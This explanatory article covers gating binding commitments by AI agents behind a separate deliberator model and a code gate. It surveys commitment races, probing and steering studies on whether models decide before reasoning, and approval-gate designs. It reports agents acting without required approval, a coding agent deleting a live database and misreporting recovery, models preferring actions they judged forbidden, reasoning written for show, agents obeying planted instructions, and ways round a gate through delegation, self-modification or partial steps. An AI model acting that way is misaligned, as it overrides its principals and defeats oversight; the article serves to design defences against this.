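# Requiring a separate model to deliberate before an AI agent can make a binding commitment

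## The safeguard and the problem it is meant to solve

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for a person or an organisation instead of only answering questions. Some of these actions are binding. If an agent signs a supply contract, transfers money or threatens to walk away from a deal, its owner may not be able to undo it easily. One proposed safeguard is to require a separate model to deliberate and give its approval before the agent can make such a commitment.

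*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or would bring a significant loss. A commitment is credible when others believe its maker will follow through. A binding commitment is a contract, threat, promise, transfer or self-modification (a change that an agent makes to its own code or goals) that its maker cannot later undo without such a loss. Commitments can be more or less binding. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) gives the example of a union leader who has repeatedly announced that they will resign unless wages rise by 50%. The leader could legally accept 10%, but would find it very hard to do so.

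Agents need some way to commit. Without one, they miss deals that would leave both sides better off, and they may have more reason to deceive each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracting mechanisms for language-model agents for this reason. A safeguard that refused every commitment would lose those gains, so the aim is to stop only the deals that an agent's principal, the party it acts for, would not have authorised. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats this authorisation, rather than the agent's ability to close a deal, as the question now facing procurement.

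### Commitment races

Suppose two firms can earn a surplus of 100 by working together, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate the split. If both agents stay flexible, they settle on 50 each. Firm A's agent could instead bind itself to "70 or no deal", for instance by irrevocably instructing the firm's contract system to reject anything lower. If Firm B's agent is still flexible when it learns of this, its best reply is to take the remaining 30. But Firm B's agent can make the same commitment, and if both do, the demands add up to 140 and both firms get nothing.

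| Payoffs (A, B) | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| A binds itself to 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that B binds itself. A earns an average of 70(1 − *p*) by binding and 50 − 20*p* by staying flexible, so binding earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4. An agent that is 70% sure the other side will stay flexible should bind itself. If its counterpart is equally sure, it should bind itself too, and then the whole surplus is lost. Even in the balanced case, where each side binds with probability 0.4, the deal fails 16% of the time and each firm averages 42 instead of 50.

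*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a general pattern in which each party gains by committing before the others, so all of them commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to yield. It will also yield to a credible threat, because once the threat has been made, yielding has the better consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

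Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other side by the time it chooses, not on clock time, because it will give in to any commitment it already knows of. The race therefore discourages deliberation in particular. An agent that studies the other side can end up having to adapt to it, so it gains an advantage by committing while still ignorant.

In Kokotajlo's worst case, two artificial general intelligences, neither of them greedy, think briefly about game theory, and each then modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. (These are two textbook rules for a fair split, and they can give different results.) When the two systems meet years later, they are locked into war. Kokotajlo also answers the objection that capable agents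 would see this coming. They will weigh the value of thinking longer, he argues, but the incentive to move first will make them commit sooner than would otherwise be best, when they know less. Kokotajlo calls the post's claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is a big one.

Bargaining theory gives some support to the core of the argument. Thomas Schelling described bargaining in 1960 as a struggle to convince others that one is committed, and economists have built formal models of the idea since the 1980s. In Pei's version, two players can each stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to a demand, and incompatible demands destroy the surplus. If they play once, neither commits to anything less than the whole surplus. In the running example, demands of 70 and 100 both fail against a rival committed to 70 and both succeed against a flexible rival, so an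 agent may as well demand 100. By that standard, "70 or no deal" is mild. Repetition can change the result. If each settlement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, the players are patient, and commitment costs are low, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every period. The theorem shows that such equilibria exist, but it doesn't show that two hurried software agents would find one.

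DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may lock in before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead make its commitment conditional, softening its demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment. But each may reject this option, reasoning that a rival who knows the demand will soften has an incentive to demand more.

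Another answer appears in the discussion under the forum version, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. A smart agent could adopt a policy that makes aggression unprofitable but still allows a deal some of the time. For example, it could accept a demand for 70 with a probability just under 5/7, so that the aggressor expects slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking fairly. A reply in the same thread objects, seemingly correctly, that this deters only a rival that expected the policy, not one that guessed wrong and has already committed itself on that guess.

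### Why telling the agent to think first may not help

The simplest remedy is a rule that the agent must deliberate before it commits. But if the same model writes the deliberation and has the power to commit, the rule does not ensure that the deliberation affects the decision. Firm A's agent could settle on 70, write a page of reasoning that arrives at 70, and sign. This is perfunctory deliberation, which is reasoning that exists because a rule requires it and does not affect the decision. Whether language models actually settle on a choice before they begin their written reasoning is an empirical question, but the race to commit first gives them a motive to do so, because the other side may bind itself while they deliberate.

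Human institutions have the same problem. US law requires federal agencies to assess a project's environmental effects before they decide on it. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined how the government had come to support the Makah Tribe's plan to resume whaling. The responsible agency signed a written agreement to back the plan in March 1996. It circulated a draft assessment only in August 1997, after opponents complained, and signed a second agreement on 13 October. Four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The court reversed a lower court's judgment for the government, writing that the required review must not be "a subterfuge designed to rationalize a decision already made". It took institutional bias as given and required the assessment to come early enough to contribute to the decision.

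For language models, a bargaining experiment provides suggestive evidence. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten contract terms. In one condition, each agent had to write a plan before every offer, naming a feature to concede and a feature to demand in return. The plans made single offers easier to follow but brought the deals no closer to efficiency. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 trials in each condition this difference could be chance. The experiment shows that compulsory reasoning can look orderly without improving the outcome, but it does not show that the agents ignored their plans.

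An agent can also break a rule in its prompt. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told several models to require explicit approval before dangerous operations and found that the instruction did not stop them from proceeding without approval.

### Acting agent, deliberator and gate

Jing's remedy is separation of duties, an old rule from accounting that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Applied to commitments, it gives three roles. The acting agent negotiates, proposes a commitment and carries it out once approved. The deliberator, a separate model or process, must reason about the proposal before approving or refusing it. The gate blocks the commitment unless a valid approval exists. A few lines of code that hold the signing key may be enough for the gate, since it need not be intelligent.

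The gate matters because a model's text has no effect until another component acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action as separate events, each with its own control. A system that passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command merges the three, leaving no point at which to intervene.

In the running example, Firm A's agent concludes that it would gain by binding itself to 70. It has no signing key, so it submits a proposal with the exact terms, its reasons and its evidence that B is still flexible. The deliberator checks the negotiation record directly. Suppose it finds that B's agent runs on similar software, has similar instructions and stopped sending messages an hour ago. The chance that B is binding itself at that moment now looks well above 0.4, so the deliberator refuses. Without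 approval, the gate keeps the key locked. A's agent can go on bargaining or propose something else, such as a commitment to 50, which would at least be compatible with a fair demand from B. If the deliberator had approved, the gate would have released the key for those terms only.

Checking a commitment before it is made also protects the value of committing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that a commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene in it afterwards. The survey's example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership was incapacitated. The deliberator cannot change a commitment once it is made, so an approved "70 or no deal" can be as rigid as Firm A needs.

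Several familiar arrangements resemble this one. In self-review, the acting agent rereads its own proposal but can still make the commitment whatever the review finds. In one configuration of *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical plants, a second call to the same model reviews each proposed action, and no new action goes to the plant unless that call accepts it. A failed call counts as a rejection. This review can block actions, but the reviewer is barely separate from the agent, and *OperAItor* warns that the two calls may share errors. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a similar loop for language-model agents, in which a check discards a flagged proposal before execution and the agent tries again. Only selected proposals trigger that check, whereas every proposed binding commitment would need one.

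When the two models disagree, the agent can still sign if the second model is only an adviser, but not if its approval is required. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) isolated the effect of such rules by holding the reviewer's output fixed and changing only its authority. When the reviewer could replace any decision, each of two small open-weight models turned 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. When a replacement required checkable evidence that the proposal broke a constraint, no correct proposal changed. Stronger models would presumably spoil fewer, but giving a reviewer more power does not always improve decisions. The deliberator described above can only approve or refuse, so it cannot substitute a worse commitment, but it can still make a false refusal, blocking a commitment that should have gone through.

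An audit can expose a bad commitment after an agent has made it and help prevent the next one, but it comes too late for the first, which is by definition hard to undo.

### What the safeguard needs

Moving the decision to a second model does not guarantee deliberation, because that model could write nothing of substance as easily as the acting agent could. The separation works only if six conditions hold.

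1. The acting agent cannot bind its owner alone. If Firm A's agent can also send an email that a court would treat as acceptance, the gate guards one door out of two.

2. The deliberator has the facts. A deliberator that sees only the agent's summary of the negotiation can judge only the summary, and the hour of silence from B's agent may not be in it.

3. The deliberator's errors differ from the agent's. Suppose 10% of proposals are bad and the deliberator misses a fifth of bad proposals. If it errs independently of the agent, 2% of all proposals end in a false approval, meaning approval of a commitment that should have been refused. If it has the agent's exact blind spots, the figure stays at 10%. Error correlation, the degree to which two models go wrong on the same cases beyond what chance would produce, decides where between those numbers a real system falls.

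4. The deliberator investigates. The power to say no is worth little to someone who does not look. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 an automated US missile defence system targeted a British plane, and its operators had one minute to override it. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts, they trusted the system, and both people on board died.

5. The deliberator does not collude with the agent. Jing cites an industry warning that separation of duties works for people because they cannot approve their own requests, while agents can route approvals through one another.

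6. The delay is affordable. While the deliberator works, B's agent may bind itself and leave Firm A with 30, so the time that deliberation takes has a price in any race. Some good deals also expire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that certain mutually beneficial agreements depend on both sides still being uncertain about the future, so that waiting for reflection destroys them. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* likewise warns that attempts to prevent rash commitments might excessively delay the ones that would reduce conflict.

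## Whether AI models decide before they reason

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer or takes an action. This reasoning may not produce the choice, because the choice may already be settled inside the model before the writing begins, which is called a pre-decision. The text looks much the same with or without a pre-decision, so researchers have examined models' internal workings or rerun the same decision many times.

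### Reading a decision and changing it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers, such as what the model will eventually do.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Firm A's agent has settled on "70 or no deal" before it starts to reason. The researcher runs several hundred negotiations, saves the activations from just before the first word of reasoning, and labels each set by whether the agent later tried to bind itself. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The researcher then tests how well the probe predicts in negotiations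 that weren't used for training. Studies usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the agent tries to bind itself than to a random case in which it doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A high score shows that the activations contain information about the eventual choice, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether the model uses it by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. Researchers average the activations from cases that ended in one choice (μ₊) and from cases that ended in the other (μ₋), and take the difference, *v* = μ₊ − μ₋. While the model runs, they add α*v* to its activations, where α sets the strength and direction of the push. If Firm A's agent then makes binding commitments more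 often, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction has no such effect, *v* has some influence on the choice.

### Tool calls predicted before the first word of reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to tool calls, the commands by which a model gets other software to search, book or pay. A tool call isn't always binding, but it is closer to a commitment than a quiz answer is, because it is an action that a model can take or decline. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Both models' weights are public, so outsiders can inspect their activations. The first benchmark, When2Call, contains thousands of requests for which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no available tool is suitable. They built the second from BFCL,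 a standard test of tool use, by mixing requests that an available tool could meet with requests that none could.

Before either model produced any reasoning tokens, the probe could predict whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. Its predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect again by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe predicted the same choice before the reasoning as at the end. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the model's choice or the probe misread it.

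The prompt alone may explain part of this success. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and a probe could do well just by detecting that. The study's main results include no comparison with a classifier given only the prompt's text, so they don't show how much the activations add.

The steering results are harder to dismiss. The table shows the share of choices that flipped when Esakkiraja and colleagues steered at the strongest setting. Each figure is based on 100 new requests.

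| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In a control test, steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices. Reasoning did not make the models harder to steer. At the same steering strength, Qwen3-4B changed its choice in 26% to 62% of cases with reasoning on, compared with 18% to 29% with it off. This may be partly because the steering applied to every token the model generated, and a model generates more tokens when it reasons.

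The responses the models wrote after a flip are the most relevant to compulsory deliberation. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Unsteered, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play the song. When steered towards a tool call, it notes the same mismatch, supposes that the user may want the song played through this function, and sets the volume to 100. Two other language models, acting as judges, sorted the steered responses into six categories. Of the 161 responses in which steering had induced a tool call and both judges agreed on the category, 156 either invented supporting facts or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

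Suppressing a tool call produced more visible hesitation. In 61 of the 88 flipped responses on which the judges agreed, the model hedged at length or wavered. In one case, the model without steering was about to search for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. With steering, it questioned whether the city name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much and ended by asking the user for more information.

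Even the strongest steering left many choices unchanged, including 89% of GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls on When2Call. The steering also continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can control the choice, but not that the choice was already final at that point.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Models without special training in reasoning also show signs of deciding before they reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five such models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Just before the reasoning began, a probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism, with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher. It did much worse on questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, with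 AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.88.

The difference matches how much the models needed to reason. When a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer can be read before it starts to reason. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic questions from 65% to 90%, but on anachronisms it scored about 87% either way.

Steering flipped these models' answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the new reasoning rested on a false premise, as when one model described Lionel Messi as a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them, which suggests that something other than the written reasoning produced the answer. But Cox and colleagues also steered the models on the tokens of the final answer, so they don't claim to have edited a decision made before the reasoning. In the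 one reasoning model they tried, they could sometimes predict the answer but had little success in changing it.

Much larger reasoning models show the same split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems that take several steps. At successive points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer and asked another language model, which saw only the text so far, whether the reasoning had indicated an answer.

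If a model reaches its answer through the written steps, readings of the answer from the text and from a probe of the model's internal state should improve together. If the internal state already contains the answer, the probe is accurate from the start and only the reading from the text improves. The difference between the two rates of improvement is zero when they advance in step. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, at 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of its written reasoning was for show even on the hard questions.

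In 215 of 522 recall questions, the probe assigned at least 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the first step onward. On one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while its internal confidence remained steady. On a question about Python, however, the model first leaned towards the answer for an older version of the language. Partway through, it identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed both its text and its internal prediction.

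This kind of backtracking was about half as frequent per step in answers where the model's confidence was high from the start, so it is some evidence of real doubt, though weak evidence about any single passage. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe at the start of the reasoning could read the answer to a recall question more accurately in larger models.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

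Even when a model needs to reason, it may settle on an answer well before it stops writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only cases in which reasoning had improved the result. On average, the answer settled about halfway through the reasoning, and the change often happened within a single sentence. Gemma 4 typically settled after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models often questioned or rechecked the answer in the remaining text, but that text had almost no influence on it.

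Actions follow a similar course. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through the reasoning. The text also announced a choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one of them the preference had settled first, usually hundreds of tokens earlier. The first half of the reasoning affected the choice and the second half was mostly perfunctory, which doesn't fit a choice made in advance.

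The clearest evidence against models deciding before they reason comes from a choice between acting and doing nothing. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave Qwen3-8B the transcript of a group conversation and asked whether an assistant should speak now, perhaps to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the transcript reached 0.631, so the activations added very little. The probe's score stayed near its starting level for most of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent caution that a probe placed at the end may only be detecting what the model has just written. This concern does not apply to the low score before the reasoning, which is the evidence against an early decision.

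They also trained a version of the same model to give the decision without reasoning. In that version, the probe scored 0.997 as soon as the model had read the prompt. So the early signal is easy to find when it exists, and training can create it.

Another way to locate a decision is to rerun it, which requires no probe. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied agents that come across an instruction planted by an attacker in a document or message. They replayed each episode up to the moment when the agent reads the planted instruction, then let it continue several times from exactly the same state. If the agent obeys in every rerun from some states and in none from the others, the state settles the matter. If it obeys in half the reruns from every state, everything depends on what happens afterwards. The measure is

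*V* = Var[*p*(*s*)] / *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*),

where *p*(*s*) is the share of reruns from state *s* in which the agent obeys and *ȳ* is the overall share. It equals 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it, so a sizeable part of the decision was now made while the model was writing. Changing only the settings that control randomness left *V* almost unchanged, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to added randomness. The researchers then restarted the agent from partway through its reasoning on a set of banking tasks. Some variation in the outcome was still open when the agent read the instruction. The reasoning had settled 36% of that variation by the time it was 30% complete, 55% by the halfway point and 62% by the 70% mark. Deliberation therefore had a real and gradual effect on the outcome, although the agent's starting situation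 still had a larger one. *V* also differed a good deal between models. It was only 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, and 0.25 for the small model SmolLM3 with or without reasoning.

The probing studies have a weakness that this method avoids. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model about to write a name must hold that name in its activations, even if it won't choose it as the answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe correctly identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer at the same spot, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. A researcher who looked only for a candidate answer in the activations could therefore mistake the model's next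 word for its decision.

Han and colleagues themselves report a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions, a probe could read the final answer more easily than the option the model would mention next, and could do so before the model had referred to any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, though Boppana and colleagues also found that models settle on answers to recall questions early. The warning applies most to probes placed in the middle of the reasoning. It seems to apply less to results from before the first word, when the model is not about to mention a candidate answer.

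### Judging that an action is wrong and preferring it anyway

An agent can also reach the right conclusion by deliberating and still not act on it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put three open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters in a simulated workspace. In each of 60 test scenarios, one available action would work but broke a stated policy, such as one on consent or on who may approve a change. The researchers asked each model whether to allow or block that action. Separately, they presented the same scenario as a choice of what to do next and measured which action the model rated most likely. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "block" but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 of the 60 scenarios. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

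The models still encoded the policy when they chose an action. A probe trained on their activations while they were judging actions could also distinguish permitted from forbidden actions while they were choosing, with a best AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88. But the judgment had little influence on the choice. Steering towards "block" reliably changed the verdict, but it shifted the preference between actions only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as steering the action directly. Okcu and colleagues give three small examples from their maze in which gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it.

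These findings count against self-review, which requires a model's judgment to restrain its own actions. Chen and colleagues found this connection to be weak. Review by a separate model doesn't depend on it, because that model's refusal blocks the commitment however strongly the agent is inclined to sign.

A milder remedy, which would probably help, is to show the agent the verdict and trust it to comply. When the researchers wrote "block" into the prompt in place of "allow", the models' preferences shifted at least nine times as far as when the researchers steered the hidden judgment. But a model may still prefer the forbidden action after such a shift, and one lapse is enough to make a binding commitment.

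The experiment scored preferences among fixed options and did not let the models reason before acting, so the rate of actual violations could be lower. In the maze, reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its own beliefs and apparent preferences. Judged by those beliefs and preferences, the average value the agent gave up by its choice fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

### When to expect a pre-decision

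The evidence is fairly consistent if what matters most is how hard the question is for the particular model. A model is likely to decide before it reasons when it can answer correctly without reasoning, as with recall questions and obvious tool calls, and when developers have trained it to give the decision directly. It is less likely to do so when the answer takes several steps that it can't do all at once. Even then, it may settle on a choice halfway through its written reasoning.

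For commitments, this suggests that an agent will often decide on a routine purchase on familiar terms before it writes anything. That may do no harm, since the quick answer is often right. Working out whether a rival is about to bind itself, and whether the chance is above or below 0.4, looks more like the hard questions. The risk is that an agent will treat such a case as routine because it resembles one. None of these experiments involved a commitment race or any other binding deal, and most used models far smaller than the strongest commercial ones. If larger models can answer more questions immediately, as the DeepSeek-R1 family suggests, they should be able to decide more cases before reasoning.

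A deliberator is also a language model, and its verdict is a choice between two options, much like the choices in these experiments. No study described here tested a model reviewing another model's proposal, so applying the findings to a reviewer is an inference, but there is no obvious reason why a reviewer would be exempt. It could settle on approval as soon as it has read a well-written proposal, especially if it thinks the proposal is its own work, and then write a page of checks. Requiring a longer page would not help much, since DeepSeek-R1 went through the same four options three times without any change in its confidence. It is probably better to ask for something the deliberator can't know at a glance, such as an estimate, based on the negotiation record, of the chance that B is binding itself.

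Checking that the deliberating model has settled on a conclusion is also not enough. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports that the similarity of an agent's activations across repeated runs gives some indication of whether its reasoning has stabilised, but not of whether its conclusion is right.

In the conversation task, Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide directly, without reasoning first. It missed 8% of the moments when it should have spoken, while the original model with reasoning missed 58%. It interrupted at 28% of the moments that called for silence, slightly more than the original's 23%. When the researchers switched its reasoning back on, it interrupted at 62% of them. A firm that trains a deliberator on correct verdicts could therefore get better verdicts by having it decide at once, but the firm would have no reasoning to inspect when an approval turned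 out to be wrong.

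## Removing the agent's power to commit on its own

A gate has to cover every way the agent can bind its owner, so designers start by listing everything the agent can do that would be hard to undo. For the agent that negotiates for Firm A, the list might look like this.

| Way of committing | What Firm A's agent might do | What the gate must control |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Accept B's terms on a trading platform | The signing key and the platform login |
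| Payment | Send B a non-refundable deposit | The bank credentials |
| Public threat or promise | Announce "70 or no deal" to B and the trade press | Messages in the firm's name |
| Delegation | Ask another of A's agents, which can sign, to accept the deal | The other agent's power to sign |
| Self-modification | Rewrite its own instructions so that it rejects anything below 70 | Changes to its instructions, memory and code |
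| Partial steps | Cancel A's only other supplier | Cancellations, deposits and exclusivity terms |

According to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act recognises contracts between software agents even when no human knew of them. Most US states have adopted this model law.

An agent could get around the gate by delegating to another agent or by modifying itself. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) blocks both in its design for agents that run on personal computers. An agent can hand a task to a child agent, but the child's actions go through the same checks as the parent's, and the child can't create further agents. An agent can read but not change the files that define its identity and tools.

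Partial steps are harder to control, because each may look harmless. Firm A's agent could order tooling that fits only B's parts, cancel the backup supplier and let a rival offer lapse, leaving A little choice but to accept B's terms. Fokou's system tracks sensitive data from one action to the next but otherwise judges each action separately. Judging them separately prevents one approval from carrying over to the next action, but it could let a series like this one through. Keeping a running estimate of what it would cost A to walk away, and triggering a review when it passes a limit, should catch many such series. It would not stop the agent from letting an offer lapse, because a gate can only block actions.

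Most of what an agent does needs no approval. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* sorts actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can reverse them. An agent can read files and edit drafts automatically. A person must approve the exact content of an email, a published grade or a software release, and destroying data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

### How the gate works

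The lecture's cautionary example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that erased a company's live database in July 2025. The owner had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it had a credential that worked on the live system. It deleted records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. A gate replaces such an instruction with a check in code, in the following steps.

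The agent proposes a commitment by filling in fixed fields instead of describing its plan in free text. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) uses four: the action, its target, its parameters and a justification. Firm A's agent would name the counterparty and state the demand of 70, the full contract text and the facts the commitment depends on, such as B not having committed yet. A request to approve "a firm negotiating position" would be too vague, because the agent could choose the terms after the approval.

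A program computes a hash of the proposal, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does, and the deliberator approves that fingerprint. If the agent then changes a 70 in the proposal to 75, the fingerprints no longer match and the gate blocks the action. The fingerprint has to cover exactly what will be sent or run. Jing's first version checked only the description of an action, so the file behind it could change after approval.

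**Single use and expiry.** Each approval contains a random number, which the gate marks as used once it has acted, so that one approval can't release the same payment twice. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised the figure to 100%. Approvals also expire, after 15 minutes in the UT Austin example. The facts can change sooner than that, so the gate rechecks the listed conditions just before it acts.

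The gate signs the approved text itself, because an agent that received the signing key could keep it. In He and Yu's design, only the control system can obtain credentials that permit changes. For each approved action, it creates a temporary credential that expires when the action is complete.

If the deliberator crashes, returns an unreadable verdict or doesn't respond, the gate blocks the commitment. Fokou's system treats a request for human approval as denied if no one answers within 300 seconds.

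The gate keeps a receipt that records what it released, on whose approval, and what happened next. This step can also fail. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 31% of the records disappeared. Adding a lock so that the processes wrote one at a time fixed the problem.

### Jing's test

Jing built such a gate for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer, dividing the work into four roles. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate applies 17 written rules to allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a person. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The planner corresponds to the acting agent, and the policy gate and executor together serve as the gate. The system has no deliberator, because the rules are ordinary code and no model reasons about the proposal.

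Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 54 are legitimate operations, 74 are openly dangerous and 122 are dangerous operations in disguise. Another 31 involve the misuse of an approval, and the remaining 32 start with something broken, such as a missing rule file.

Three commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were only told to seek approval. They judged 150 of the cases five times each and permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures overstate how often the models went ahead without asking, because Jing counts a request for confirmation as permission. One model never refused anything, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its calls. Jing assumes that an agent working alone would approve its own request. This is harsh on the models but fair for this set-up, since asking protects nobody unless someone else answers.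 The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

The next table shows the results as Jing added layers of protection outside the model. A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can change.

| Protection | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate operations refused |
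|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It blocks the agent's access to most of the computer without evaluating any proposal. For commitments, this suggests that removing the agent's other ways to sign or pay may matter as much as the quality of the approval step.

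The sandbox also caused all six false refusals among the 54 legitimate operations. Jing traces them to gate rules that permitted work in places the sandbox blocked. Firm A would have the same problem if the deliberator approved a deposit larger than the bank's transfer limit.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) succeeded, but not the five that the simulation had predicted. A separate measure of false approvals, which again counts requests for confirmation as permission, remained at 23.0% for the full system.

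Testing exposed four defects that Jing had not found by reviewing the design. One was a coding error that made two kinds of request fail every time. The gate recorded each failure as a refusal, so the system looked safer than it was. Designers should therefore test a gate by attempting real actions on harmless decoys, and check that it approves good proposals as well as blocking bad ones.

All of this concerns commands on a single computer, where forbidden actions are fairly easy to list. A rule that separates a prudent demand for 70 from a reckless one is much harder to write.

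### Parallax and Sovereign Agentic Loops

Parallax (Fokou) and Sovereign Agentic Loops (He and Yu) also keep the agent from acting directly, but their approval steps involve more judgment than Jing's rules do.

In Parallax, the agent runs in a process that can't open files or use tools. It can only send proposals to a second process, which puts them through up to four checks. Written rules come first, then a pattern matcher and a small trained classifier, then a language model different from the agent's, and finally a person. The language model most resembles a deliberator. It sees only the proposed action and not the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to manipulate but gives it less context.

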